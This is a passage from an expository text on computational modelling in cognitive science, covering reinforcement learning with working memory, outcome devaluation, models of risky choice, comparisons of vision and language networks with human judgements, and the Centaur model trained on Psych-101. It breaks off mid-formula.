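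Collins and Frank separated habit learning from working memory in 2012 by varying the number of images in a block from two to six. A habit learner adjusts the values for each image separately, so it should learn about an image equally fast however many others are in the block. Working memory can hold only a few things at once. People were nearly perfect with two images and learned more slowly as the number grew. Collins and Frank's model therefore combined a fast, forgetful memory with a slow habit learner. *Age-related differences in prefrontal glutamate are associated with increased working memory decay* (2023) used the same design to attribute apparent learning problems to memories that fade faster.

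The slow part of that model now looks wrong as well. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven data sets with 594 people, focusing on their mistakes. Each image has two wrong buttons. If people learn from bad outcomes, their mistakes should tend to be the wrong button they have tried less often. This was true when there were few images. With six images, the tendency disappeared in four of the five data sets that had lists that long, and in two data sets people late in learning favoured the mistake they had made more often. Every version of the older model predicted that people would keep avoiding old mistakes.

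The model that fitted best keeps the working memory but replaces the habit learner with a process that strengthens the link between an image and a button every time the person presses that button for that image, whether or not it is correct. On its own, this process never gets better than chance. But working memory steers the first few choices towards the right button, so the process soon repeats mostly correct answers. Together, the two produce behaviour much like that of a learner that tracks value. The older model had reproduced how accuracy rose with practice and fell with longer lists, so those results alone gave little reason to doubt it.

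Other recent work has also found memory where standard models assumed gradual learning. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) replaced parts of a standard model with neural networks and found that running values are too simple a summary of what people remember. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) describes a program that an automated search found for a task with four options. The researchers first took one line for a gradual learning rule, but when they simplified the program, they found that the line could just overwrite the chosen option's old value with the latest reward.

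People tend to repeat a choice whatever its result, and Collins notes that researchers can mistake this for a difference between learning from good and bad outcomes. Suppose a player learns equally from both, with a learning rate of 0.3, and values a slot machine at 0.5. A win raises the value by 0.15 and a loss lowers it by 0.15. If choosing the machine also makes it more attractive by 0.1, whatever the result, the net change is +0.25 after a win and −0.05 after a loss. A model with separate learning rates for wins and losses but no repetition term can match these changes with rates of 0.5 and 0.1, so the player would appear to learn five times as much from wins as from losses.

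Researchers can guard against this by including a model with a repetition term among the candidates, but model comparison may not identify that model even when it is the true one. The five slot-machine models in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* are random choice with a fixed bias, a noisy rule of staying after a win and switching after a loss, the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the choice kernel, and a combination of the last two. The combination usually lost the comparison even when it had generated the data. It has four parameters, and setting one of them to zero reduces it to the Rescorla-Wagner rule, while setting another to zero reduces it to the choice kernel. If either influence is weak, a simpler model fits almost as well, and standard comparison methods penalise extra parameters. A researcher therefore cannot safely conclude from a simpler model's win that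 the person had no tendency to repeat. None of the five models has separate learning rates for wins and losses, so the paper's confusion matrix cannot be used to assess how often such learning rates are confused with a tendency to repeat.

### Changing what the outcome is worth

Experimenters used outcome devaluation to separate habits from goal-directed actions long before the two-step task. As Akam and colleagues describe it, an animal learns to press one lever for food pellets of one flavour and another lever for pellets of a different flavour. The experimenter then makes one flavour unappealing, for instance by pairing it with illness away from the levers. Finally, the animal gets access to the levers again, but they no longer deliver food.

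An animal that presses a lever to get a particular food should now prefer the lever for the unspoiled flavour. One that relies on stored values should press both as before, since neither lever has ever led to anything bad. The levers must deliver no food during the test, because otherwise a habit learner could get the spoiled pellet, dislike it and adjust. Using two levers rules out the possibility that the animal is merely less hungry or less active. Early in training, animals usually shift to the lever for the unspoiled flavour. After long training under suitable conditions, they often do not, although their earlier lever-pressing may have looked the same.

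Better fitting could not have revealed whether the choices came from planning or habit. If each lever always delivers its flavour and each flavour is worth 1, a habit learner ends up with a stored value of 1 for both levers. A planner multiplies the probability of delivery by the flavour's worth and also gets 1 for both. From then on, the two assign the same probability to every press, however many presses the experimenter records. Once one flavour is worth nothing, the planner's value for its lever drops to zero, while the habit learner's stored value is still 1. Devaluation therefore shows whether a system keeps taking its usual route to an outcome that has lost its worth, which is a different test from blocking that route to see whether the system will find another.

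Daw and colleagues saw the drifting payouts of the two-step task as an extension of this one-time test that gives hundreds of informative choices instead of a few. But when the worth of the two screens keeps changing in the same way, a learner can acquire a fixed rule for dealing with the changes, like the one that infers which screen is good. A single devaluation of a new kind would reveal such a rule. Suppose the experimenter announced, between rounds, that coins from the pink screen no longer counted. A planner that had been choosing B would switch to A immediately, even if it misunderstood how unusual rounds work. The learner with the fixed rule would keep choosing B until it learned otherwise from experience.

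Devaluation is harder to carry out with people. *Exploring Habits in Anorexia Nervosa* (2025) describes the slips-of-action task, in which participants learn which response to each picture earns points. They then see that some outcomes have lost their value, and have to respond only to pictures that lead to outcomes that are still valuable. Responding to the wrong picture counts as a slip into habit, but a person might also slip because they forgot which outcomes had lost their value. Gillan and colleagues found in 2015 that the habit component of people's two-step choices did not predict how habitually they behaved after a devaluation. This result is hard to interpret because several human tests of this sort have turned out to be poor at detecting habits. Practice, which makes animals less sensitive to devaluation, also had little effect on the two-step measure in *No substantial change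 in the balance between model-free and model-based control* (2019), a training study with 33 people. Either the human devaluation tests fail to detect some habits, or much of what the two-step task counts as habit is something else.

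## Choices between gambles, from simple rules to neural networks

In studies of risky choice, people choose between gambles with stated payoffs and odds. Two well-known theories predict many of the same choices, although in one people weigh all the information and in the other they stop at the first difference that is large enough.

### Weighing everything or comparing one thing at a time

In cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, people turn each payoff into a subjective value and each probability into a decision weight. They multiply the two, add up the results for each gamble, and choose the gamble with the higher total. A gamble that pays x dollars with probability p, and otherwise nothing, is worth

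w(p) × x^0.88, where w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

The exponents are Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for a typical person. The function w gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. In the full theory, losses also count about twice as much as gains of the same size.

The priority heuristic involves no multiplying or adding. Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues (2013), in *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, give its steps for gambles that involve only gains:

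1. Compare the smallest gain each gamble can pay. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, choose the gamble with the better minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of those minimum gains. If they differ by at least ten percentage points, choose the gamble that is less likely to pay its minimum.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the larger maximum gain.

The table works three choices through both theories.

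| Choice | Prospect theory's values | What decides in the heuristic | Prospect theory picks | Heuristic picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $40, or $30 for sure | 15.6 and 19.9 | minimum gain ($0 or $30) | sure $30 | sure $30 |
| 20% chance of $40, or 25% chance of $30 | 6.7 and 5.8 | maximum gain ($40 or $30) | $40 gamble | $40 gamble |
| 80% chance of $40, or $6 for sure | 15.6 and 4.8 | minimum gain ($0 or $6) | $40 gamble | sure $6 |

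The first two choices are a version of a classic puzzle. The second divides both chances of winning in the first by four, which shouldn't change anyone's preference if people multiply the subjective value of each payoff by its true probability, but most people switch. Prospect theory attributes the switch to the distorted weights, while the priority heuristic attributes it to a different reason deciding each choice. We therefore need the third choice to distinguish between the two theories.

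Tests on ordinary sets of gambles gave mixed results. The heuristic's inventors found that it predicted the majority's choice better than prospect theory did across 260 problems. In later work, prospect theory was better at predicting individuals' choices. In Pachur and colleagues' first experiment, 40 students chose between 24 pairs of gambles with similar expected values (a gamble's average payoff over many plays). The heuristic predicted 62.6% of the choices and prospect theory 58.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Prospect theory used parameters from earlier studies, so fitting it to these students might have closed the gap. The students were also rather inconsistent when they repeated some of the problems 45 minutes later.

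The experimenters had also hidden each payoff and probability behind a box that students had to click to read. Somebody who weighs and adds should often move from a payoff to its probability. Somebody who uses the heuristic should more often move between the same item in the two gambles, such as the two minimum gains. Assuming that everyone first reads each box once, weighing and adding predicts that 57% of moves will be of the first kind and 14% of the second. The heuristic predicts 42–50% and 25–33%, depending on the problem. The actual figures were about 36% and 24%, which are closer to the heuristic's predictions. But how often the students opened each box fitted neither theory well. Of ten comparisons, three supported the heuristic, two supported weighing and adding, and five supported neither.

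In a second experiment, Pachur and colleagues used gambles where the two theories predicted opposite choices. People seemed to rely more on the heuristic in difficult problems, where the expected values were close, and to weigh payoffs against probabilities more in easy ones, where one gamble was much better, as in the third choice in the table. Their clicks differed less between the two kinds of problem than their choices did. Moves between the same item in the two gambles made up 21.7% of the total in the difficult problems and 18.9% in the easy ones.

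Clicks show what people looked at, but not how they used it. *The Dynamics of Decision Making in Risky Choice*, an eye-tracking study from 2012, describes a class of models in which people integrate the information automatically, without deliberate calculation. Such a process need not produce the ordered sequence of clicks that step-by-step multiplication would. Evidence against the priority heuristic would not establish weighing either, since other simple rules can produce similar choices. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* describes a rule that finds the attribute on which the options differ most and picks whichever option is better on it. The rule doesn't require calculating what an option is worth, but under many conditions it produces the same choices as models that do.

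The priority heuristic does badly at forecasting what share of people will choose each gamble. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) scored models by how many people's choices one would have to average to predict the next person's choice as well as the model did. The heuristic scored 0.57, and a version of prospect theory with random variation in choices scored 7.2. Much of that difference comes from the random variation, because prospect theory without it scored only 0.97. A model that predicts everyone will make the same choice scores poorly whenever people are divided, even if its mechanism is right.

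### Letting a network find the theory

Earlier influential papers on risky choice used a few dozen problems. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) introduced a collection of more than 13,000, now known as choices13k, with over 240,000 human judgements. Workers on Amazon's online marketplace Mechanical Turk each saw 20 pairs of gambles and chose repeatedly from each pair. Typically, about 16 people saw each pair, and the researchers recorded the proportion of choices that went to each gamble.

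In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) used 9,831 of these problems to compare whole classes of theory. For each class, they trained a neural network that could learn any function the class allowed. The expected-utility network, for example, could assign any subjective value to a payoff but had to multiply that value by the true probability and add up the results. Accuracy in the table is the share of held-out problems on which the model favoured the same gamble as most people.

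| Class of theory | What the network could learn | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | a value for each payoff | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | also a weight for each probability | 82.3% |
| Context-dependent | any function of both gambles together | 84.8% |

An intermediate class of models could combine a gamble's payoffs and probabilities in any way but had to value each gamble separately. It predicted choices better than prospect theory, and removing that restriction brought the biggest improvement. The researchers then restored parts of the structure to find out which kind of context mattered. Most of the benefit came from letting the value of a payoff depend on the payoffs in the other gamble. None of 21 other published theories, several of which included some form of context, beat prospect theory on these data.

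An unrestricted network offers little psychological insight, so Peterson and colleagues looked for the problems on which its predictions differed most from those of the classic theories. Many involved a dominated gamble, one that is worse than its rival whatever happens. They then built a simpler model that blends two value functions and two probability weightings in proportions that depend on the gambles, and gives every dominated gamble the same fixed chance of being chosen. This model reached 84.2%. One of its value functions counts losses more heavily than equal gains, and one of its probability weightings exaggerates small probabilities, much as in prospect theory.

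The simpler model is easier to read than the unrestricted network, but it doesn't necessarily describe what people do. Peterson and colleagues wrote that turning it into a model of the process would take further human ingenuity. The accuracies also do little to narrow down the mechanism, as a different kind of search on the same collection illustrates. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) reports an automated search for short formulas that rediscovered both expected utility and prospect theory. Its prospect-theory formula got 82.4% right, about the same as the network version. The best formula it found transforms payoffs and probabilities in a similar way, but then counts only the advantage of each gamble over the other.

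The data are also averages over people. If 75% of choices went to one gamble, each person may have chosen it three times in four, or half the people may always have chosen it while the other half chose at random. A network trained on the averages gets the same score in both cases.

### Online choices and laboratory choices

In 2024, researchers in Darmstadt tested how well such networks transfer between collections of choices. They compared choices13k with an older collection, in which 446 people at two Israeli universities had chosen between the gambles in 150 pairs. The two experiments used similar tasks and drew their gambles from the same range of possibilities. Since 150 pairs are too few to train a network from scratch, the researchers first trained one on simulated choices from a psychological model and then adjusted it to the real ones.

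This network's predictions of the share of people who would choose a gamble were typically off by about 7 percentage points on held-out laboratory problems and about 17 on the online problems. Networks trained on choices13k did well on held-out online problems but transferred poorly to the laboratory problems. A simpler method trained on the same online choices transferred better. Its inputs included features designed by psychologists, such as the probability that one gamble pays more than the other.

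Few problems appeared in both collections, so the researchers could not compare people's answers directly. They gave the same gambles to a network trained on laboratory data and one trained on online data, and looked for features that predicted where the two would disagree. The networks disagreed most when one gamble was clearly better. For example, a coin toss that pays $10 or $20 dominates one that pays $10 or $15, and hardly anyone should prefer the second. On problems with a dominated gamble, the share of choices that went to the better option was mostly between 84% and 100% in the laboratory and between 62% and 97% online. The online-trained network had learned the lower online rates and never made extreme predictions.

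The researchers suspected that the online workers had responded more randomly. To test this, they took the laboratory network's predictions and added two kinds of noise. A fraction of people guess. For everyone else, the log-odds of choosing a gamble, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), shrink by a constant factor. The best estimates were that 27.6% guessed and that the factor was 0.62. Suppose that 95% of laboratory participants would choose the better gamble:

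1. The log-odds are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Multiplied by 0.62 they become 1.82, which corresponds to a probability of 86%.
2. The guessers choose it 50% of the time, so the overall rate is 0.724 × 86% + 0.276 × 50% = 76%.

A laboratory rate of 60% would fall only to 55%, so the noise changes the rate most when the choice is easiest. Adding the noise reduced the typical error on the online problems from about 16 to 12 percentage points. Measured in squared error, this closed more than half of the gap to the networks trained on online choices.

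The two noise parameters were estimated from the online choices, so the result explains the mismatch after the fact rather than predicting it. It also leaves part of the gap unexplained. For instance, people may have behaved differently online because they had fewer rounds with feedback. Still, the result casts doubt on part of what the best network in 2021 had added. Dominated gambles were among the problems where that network most outperformed the classic theories, and they are also where online workers differed most from people in the laboratory. Peterson and colleagues had confirmed their main results on 1,000 new problems with new participants, but they recruited those participants online too, so the second sample had the same kind of noise and could not show whether the network had learned it.

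### Building a theory into the network

The simulated choices came from a psychological model called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools). It bases each simulated choice on the sum of a person's best estimate of the difference in expected value, the average result of a few imagined plays, and random noise. Some of the imagined plays are distorted, for instance by treating all payoffs as equally likely or by expecting the worst. On the forecasting measure where prospect theory scored 7.2 people, BEAST scored 15.2.

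*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) combines BEAST with a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The trees receive a description of the gambles, features based on the psychological ideas in BEAST, and BEAST's own prediction. This hybrid won an open competition to predict choices in 60 problems entrants had not seen, with a score of 23.7 people. A purely behavioural model based on BEAST came second with 22.7. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came sixteenth out of twenty, with 15.2.

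A later test used 15 experiments that various researchers had run with different participants and procedures. Plonsky and colleagues scored predictions on a scale from 0% for guessing to 100% for their estimate of the noise ceiling. When the training data included other people and other problems from the same experiments, the scores were:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| BEAST, with its original settings | 36% |
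| Best of 53 other behavioural models, a form of prospect theory | 93.8% |
| Hybrid | 94.8% |

BEAST did badly because it assumes that people respond strongly to differences in expected value, and in many of these experiments they did not. It still ranked the problems fairly well by how popular each gamble would be, and the trees could correct the remaining errors. So a theory's predictions can be useful inputs to another model even when they are very inaccurate.

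The researchers then trained the hybrid on 14 experiments and tested it on the fifteenth, repeating this for each experiment. Its average score fell to 85.3%. Some problems had appeared in more than one experiment, which allowed a stricter comparison with a benchmark that assumed people would choose as they had on the same problem in the other experiments. The hybrid scored 91.6% on these problems, and its squared error was 10% lower than the benchmark's. None of the 53 behavioural models achieved this.

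These scores are for the whole hybrid, so we can't tell from them how much of the transfer came from the theory and how much from training on 14 varied experiments. The Darmstadt study tested the effect of theory more directly by comparing online-trained networks that had first learned to imitate BEAST with others that had not. The BEAST-trained networks' mean squared error on laboratory problems was lower by about 0.0037, a sizeable gain given that the network trained on laboratory choices had a total error of 0.0053. Theory also remained useful within choices13k when there was more data. Even when the hybrid trained on 90% of the problems, removing the psychological features made its predictions significantly worse, though removing BEAST's own prediction hardly mattered.

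BEAST predicts choices well, but that doesn't show that people choose by a similar process. Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, looked for signs of simple rules in the choices of 686 people from the competition data. The eight rules include picking the gamble whose worst payoff is higher and picking the one whose most likely payoff is higher. A choice can be attributed to any rule that would lead to it, and an index measures how far a person's choices can be attributed to just a few rules. Seror then fitted prospect theory to each person's choices, simulated choices from the fitted model, and calculated the same index for them. For 61.5% of people, the real choices were more concentrated on a few rules than the simulated ones would plausibly be. When the choices were simulated with BEAST instead, the figure was 52.9%.

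The excess was small, at 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, and depended on the problems. When Seror allowed for the chance selection of gambles as well as the randomness of choices, the figure for prospect theory fell from about 62% to 23%. In a separate experiment with 139 people, only 1.4% showed more concentration than predicted by a model that let each person count gains and losses from a different starting point.

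## Image similarity judgements and twenty vision networks

Researchers comparing models of risky choice had at most a few hundred thousand judgements. There are millions for image similarity, so it is a good test of whether more data can separate rival models. The largest collection, THINGS, holds 4.7 million answers from people picking the odd one out of three photographs, and it covers 1,854 objects.

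*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) used these answers to score vision networks trained for other purposes. The two best were a network trained to match images with captions and an ordinary image classifier. Avitan and Golan saw this tie between such different networks as a warning. They used model recovery to check whether the standard method could identify the right network.

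### From features to choices

A vision network turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, one for each unit in its last layer before any labels. The twenty networks in the study have between 512 and 4,096 of them. A network might represent the right things but give them different weights than people do, so researchers learn a linear map W, a square grid of weights that mixes the old features into new ones. The similarity S of two pictures is the sum of the products of their new features. For pictures a, b and c, the model's choice rule is

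P(a is the odd one out) = exp(S_bc / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)]

Picture a is the likely odd one out if b and c are the most similar pair. The temperature T sets how random the choices are. Suppose the similarity S is 3 for a dog and a cat, and 1 for either animal and a car. The model then picks the car 79% of the time at T = 1 and 58% of the time at T = 2.

Avitan and Golan fitted a separate map for each network to 4.5 million of the human judgements, minimising the negative log-likelihood plus a penalty for remixing the features more than necessary. They then adjusted each network's T until the average probability of its most probable answer matched the human noise ceiling of 67.8%. This doesn't change which answer is most probable, but it makes the simulated answers about as variable as the human ones.

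The map can hide differences between networks. Suppose one network has a unit for an object's size and a unit for how animal-like it is, while another has units for the sum and the difference of the two. Their raw similarities differ, but a map can turn either set of features into the other, so the two networks can make identical predictions after fitting. In general, if the features of network B equal those of network A multiplied by an invertible matrix M, then B with the map M⁻¹W has the same similarities as A with the map W, because M and M⁻¹ cancel, as in Anderson's proof about mental images. The features of real networks are not exact linear transformations of one another, so simulations are needed to measure how much the map hides.

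### Which network generated the answers?

Avitan and Golan used each fitted network in turn to generate synthetic answers to new random triplets. They then returned all twenty networks to their original features and fitted new maps to the synthetic data. The winner was the network that predicted the most answers correctly on photographs it had not been fitted to. They ran this contest 600 times for each of 18 dataset sizes, with each network generating the data 30 times.

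Guessing would identify the true network 5% of the time. The method identified it less than 20% of the time with a few thousand training triplets, less than half the time with 100,000, and just under 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. The extra triplets reused the same photographs, so they may have added little information about how a map should treat new photographs.

When Avitan and Golan added ten more networks, recovery levelled off near 70%. They also checked whether the winner had the same kind of training as the true network (learning from labels, from images alone, or from images with captions). The kind of training matched only slightly more often than the network itself did, so most wrong winners had a different kind of training from the true network.

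The method often wrongly picked CLIP ResNet-50, a network trained on captioned images, as the source of data that other networks had generated. Four networks predicted their own data so poorly that, on average, more than one other network predicted it better. The table compares two networks that predicted people well with three that the method often failed to identify.

| Network | Correct on human judgements | Shift caused by the map | Effective dimensionality after fitting |
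|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 59.6% | 0.17 | 16 |
| ViT-L/16 | 59.3% | 0.21 | 50 |
| EfficientNet B7 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 218 |
| NASNet Large | 51.1% | 0.52 | 118 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 50.7% | 0.62 | 53 |

The shift is one minus the correlation between a network's pairwise dissimilarities before and after the map is applied. A large shift means the map had to distort the network's geometry a lot to match people. Effective dimensionality measures how many independent directions the features vary in. It equals (Σλ)² / Σλ², where λ is the variance along each direction. This gives 10 for ten directions with equal variance and close to 1 if a single direction dominates.

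A regression across all pairs of networks linked both measures to misidentification. Networks with large shifts were harder to recover from their own data and worse at predicting other networks' data. This is expected because all the generating networks had first been fitted to people. CLIP ResNet-50 was already close to the human pattern, so it needed only a small change to match any of them, while EfficientNet B7 had to relearn a large distortion from noisy answers each time.

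High effective dimensionality in the generating network was also associated with poor recovery, but this result is less certain because the effect was no longer significant when Avitan and Golan used a different measure of dimensionality. The effect of the shift remained. Recovery was no better when every network had only 500 features, so differences in the size of the map did not explain the errors either.

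CLIP ResNet-50 also scored highest on the real human judgements, but this is weaker evidence because it so often scores highest when it should not.

### Prediction against identification

An obvious remedy is to use less flexible maps. For each of four kinds of map, the table gives the networks' average accuracy on the human judgements and the gap between the best and worst networks. The weights are for a network with 1,024 features.

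| Map | Weights to learn | Average accuracy | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 43.2% | 16.8 points |
| Reweight each feature | 1,024 | 49.4% | 15.9 points |
| Mix into 30 new features | 30,720 | 55.7% | 8.2 points |
| Full map | 1,048,576 | 55.5% | 8.9 points |

Mixing the features raises accuracy by making the networks more alike. Without a map, ViT-L/16 is almost six percentage points more accurate than CLIP ResNet-50, but with a full map it is slightly less accurate. When Avitan and Golan repeated the recovery test with different maps, the more flexible maps, which predicted people's judgements better, made the true network harder to identify.

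The most rigid comparison is not necessarily the best, because a comparison without a map could lead researchers to reject the right network for a rather minor reason, such as weighting the same features differently than people do. Independent knowledge of the mechanism is a better basis for restricting a model. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) tested this on a simulated zebrafish whose wiring the researchers knew. An unconstrained model largely missed how one group of cells influenced another and produced oscillations that the simulated fish did not have. A second model, built with a list of the possible connections between the two groups but not their strengths, recovered the correct pattern of influence.

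With the largest datasets in Avitan and Golan's study, the true network predicted the answers best most of the time, at many times the chance rate, so good prediction is still some evidence of which network produced the answers. The exact figures depend on the twenty candidates and the task, and may also depend on the score. Avitan and Golan compared the networks by counting correct predictions, and the negative log-likelihood might have separated some of them better.

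### Making the models disagree

Random triplets are also a weak test, because good models agree about most of them. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) instead uses images built so that two networks give incompatible answers, which means at least one network must be wrong about what people see.

They illustrate the need for this with a network that learns to tell pets from wild animals. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network that detected traces of the camera could be very accurate on held-out photographs. It might even be more accurate than a network that used the animals' appearance as people do. Exposing this shortcut requires images from outside the training distribution.

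For handwritten digits, the method starts with random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise a score. If network A is supposed to find a 7 and network B a 3, the score is

min{P_A(7), 1 − P_A(3), P_B(3), 1 − P_B(7)}

where P_A(7) is the probability A gives to the image containing a 7. The score is high only if each network is confident that its own digit is there and the other is not. Golan and colleagues aimed for scores of at least 0.75. They showed the images to people, mixed with ordinary ones, and asked how likely it was that each digit was present. A second experiment used small photographs in ten categories, such as cats and horses.

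| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 9 | 7 |
| Controversial images | 720 | 420 in each of two batches |
| Ordinary images | 100 | 60 |
| People | 30 | 60 |
| Best predictor overall | a generative model | a hybrid model |
| Best predictors on ordinary images | discriminative models | a discriminative model |

A discriminative model learns only to map images to labels. A generative model learns what images of each class look like and picks the class that best accounts for a given image. The hybrid does some of both. Images made to have two ordinary discriminative networks disagree mostly looked meaningless to people, although both networks were confident about them. When the images were made to have a discriminative network and the best generative one disagree, people usually saw the digit the generative network chose.

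The ranking on ordinary images was therefore a misleading guide to which network would match people on other images. The results give some support to the idea that people recognise things partly by knowing what those things look like. But no network reached the noise ceiling in either experiment, and a correct model of human recognition should not have lost to other networks on ordinary digits.

Adversarial training, which uses correctly labeled images altered to fool a discriminative network, can make the network more robust. Networks trained this way came second to the hybrid on the photographs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared four robust networks on newly generated controversial images. For all four, agreement with the 60 participants was indistinguishable from chance, although people's answers were highly predictable from other people's.

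The approach also works for similarity judgements. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, the six candidate models predicted clearly different similarity patterns for faces chosen to be controversial, but not for random faces. The study compared only the order of the dissimilarities, which avoided the problem of flexible maps because there were no extra parameters to fit.

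### Sentences that people reject

*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to nine language models. The simplest was a table of how often pairs of words occur together, and the most advanced included GPT-2, an early relative of today's chatbots. One hundred people saw pairs of eight-word sentences and chose the sentence in each pair that they thought they would be more likely to encounter.

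On randomly paired sentences from Reddit and other sources, the models did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices, and even the word-pair table did quite well. The researchers then searched for pairs of natural sentences that two models ranked in opposite orders. One pair was "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" and "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him". GPT-2 gave the second sentence about 100 million times the probability of the first. ELECTRA scored the first much higher, and all ten people who saw the pair chose it. GPT-2 was still among the best models on such pairs. Six of the nine models fell significantly below the noise ceiling.

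A further set of sentences came from replacing words one at a time to lower a sentence's probability under one model without lowering it under another. These sentences separated the models more strongly, and the three weakest models predicted people's choices far less than half the time. Accuracy on these pairs is useful only for comparing models. When two models disagree about which of two sentences is likelier, exactly one of them matches each person's choice, so their accuracies average 50% however good both models are.

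The researchers also paired altered sentences with their originals. They scored each model only on pairs built so that that model rated the altered sentence at least as probable as the original. The 50% average does not constrain this score. If a model judged sentences as people do, people should choose the altered sentence at least half the time. Instead, people systematically preferred the original, even on the pairs built for GPT-2, and all nine models scored below chance.

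People may judge garbled sentences by a different process from the one they use in ordinary reading, but their answers were not random. At least nine out of ten people agreed on 60% of the pairs in which both sentences were altered, so there was a pattern for a model of human judgement to predict. The models that failed are now old, and Golan and colleagues thought that stronger ones might close the gap. The more lasting result is that a crude table of word pairs could tie with GPT-2 until researchers chose sentences to separate them.

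### Different inputs, same activity

Experiments with controversial stimuli compare outputs, but Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) examined the intermediate stages of networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a perceiver cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activity at some stage of a network as a natural image or sound does.

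1. Record the network's activity at the chosen stage for a natural image, such as a photograph of a dog.
2. Start with random noise, and adjust its pixels until the activity at that stage matches.
3. Check that the network gives the result the same label as the photograph. If the match is close, all later stages match too.
4. Ask people to sort the result into one of 16 categories.

If a network discards only information that people also ignore when recognising objects, people should still see a dog in a metamer of a dog image. People usually recognised metamers from early stages. For metamers from the last stages of ten standard vision networks, their answers were near chance, and many of the images looked like noise. Results were similar for networks that learned without labels and for two networks trained to recognise words in speech, whose late-stage metamers sounded like noise.

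Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, but they were still harder to recognise than natural images. Other networks also failed to recognise many of the metamers that people failed on. This suggests that each network ignores its own particular set of differences between images, rather than all networks sharing one non-human set.

At the time of the experiments, two of the vision networks ranked first and second on a benchmark for predicting activity in the brain's visual system. Across 26 networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between benchmark scores and how recognisable the metamers were. Many of these scores come from fitted regressions, which could hide a mismatch much as the linear map does with similarity judgements.

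Failing the metamer test can rule out a network as a full account of human recognition, but passing it is weak evidence that the network is one. A system that copied its input would pass, because only the original image could produce the same activity. Researchers also cannot run the test in reverse, because they have no way to generate metamers for a human brain.

### Training networks on human judgements

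Engineers can train networks on similarity judgements as well as use them to score networks. The linear map from 2022 already improved predictions for new images and for two other sets of human judgements. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) changed the networks themselves. They first fitted a map to one large network so that its similarities matched the THINGS judgements. They then used this network as a teacher to label triplets from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained other networks to reproduce the labels.

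The researchers tested the original and retrained networks on new judgements from 473 people. For triplets that mixed broad categories, the original networks matched the majority answer 36–57% of the time, and the retrained ones 66–69%. The retrained networks also tended to be less certain on triplets that people took longer to judge. One original network placed lizards near plants with similar colours and textures, but after retraining it placed them near other animals.

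The networks also generalised better. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested them on classification from a single labelled example per class, and accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases. Accuracy also improved when the test images came from different subgroups of a category than the training images, and it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify.

Work on other kinds of judgement suggests the same conclusion. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) describes video networks trained on human judgements of how similar social scenes are. After training, one network's predictions explained 16% of the variation in judgements on test pairs, up from 4%, against a noise ceiling of 21%. The network remained as good at recognising actions. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) reports that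 a model tuned on human judgements also improved on similarity benchmarks it had not been trained on.

Better generalisation is good evidence that a network relies less on some shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it works as people do. In Feather and colleagues' comparison, networks that performed better on unusual images did not have metamers that were more recognisable to people. Running the metamer test on networks before and after training on human judgements would therefore reveal more about their mechanism than another accuracy score.

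This training may make it harder to tell which network is most like people. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks with quite different internal similarities became much more alike after training, as Avitan and Golan's networks did after fitting. A network can also match human similarity judgements well without being trained on them. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that networks trained only to sort images into very broad categories matched the THINGS judgements better than a wide range of other networks, many of them trained on far more data.

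## Centaur, a language model trained on ten million human choices

Centaur learned from 160 experiments, including slot-machine games, gambles, memory tests and the two-step task, whereas the networks in the previous cases each learned to imitate people on one kind of task. It predicts people's choices better than nearly all the specialised cognitive models, but psychologists disagree about what it has learned.

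### Turning experiments into text

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, along with Psych-101, the collection of experiments it learned from. They rewrote each experiment as plain text. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, with the instructions first, then what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened on each trial. In one experiment, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens. The text for a trial gives the garden, how leafy and branchy the tree is, the key the person pressed (I to plant, J to reject) and the points they got. Psych-101 contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people.

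The starting point was Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters that the company Meta had trained to predict text. Binz and colleagues left these parameters fixed and added small adapters. Where a layer of Llama multiplies its input X by a grid of weights W, the adapted layer computes

output = X × W + α × X × L₁ × L₂

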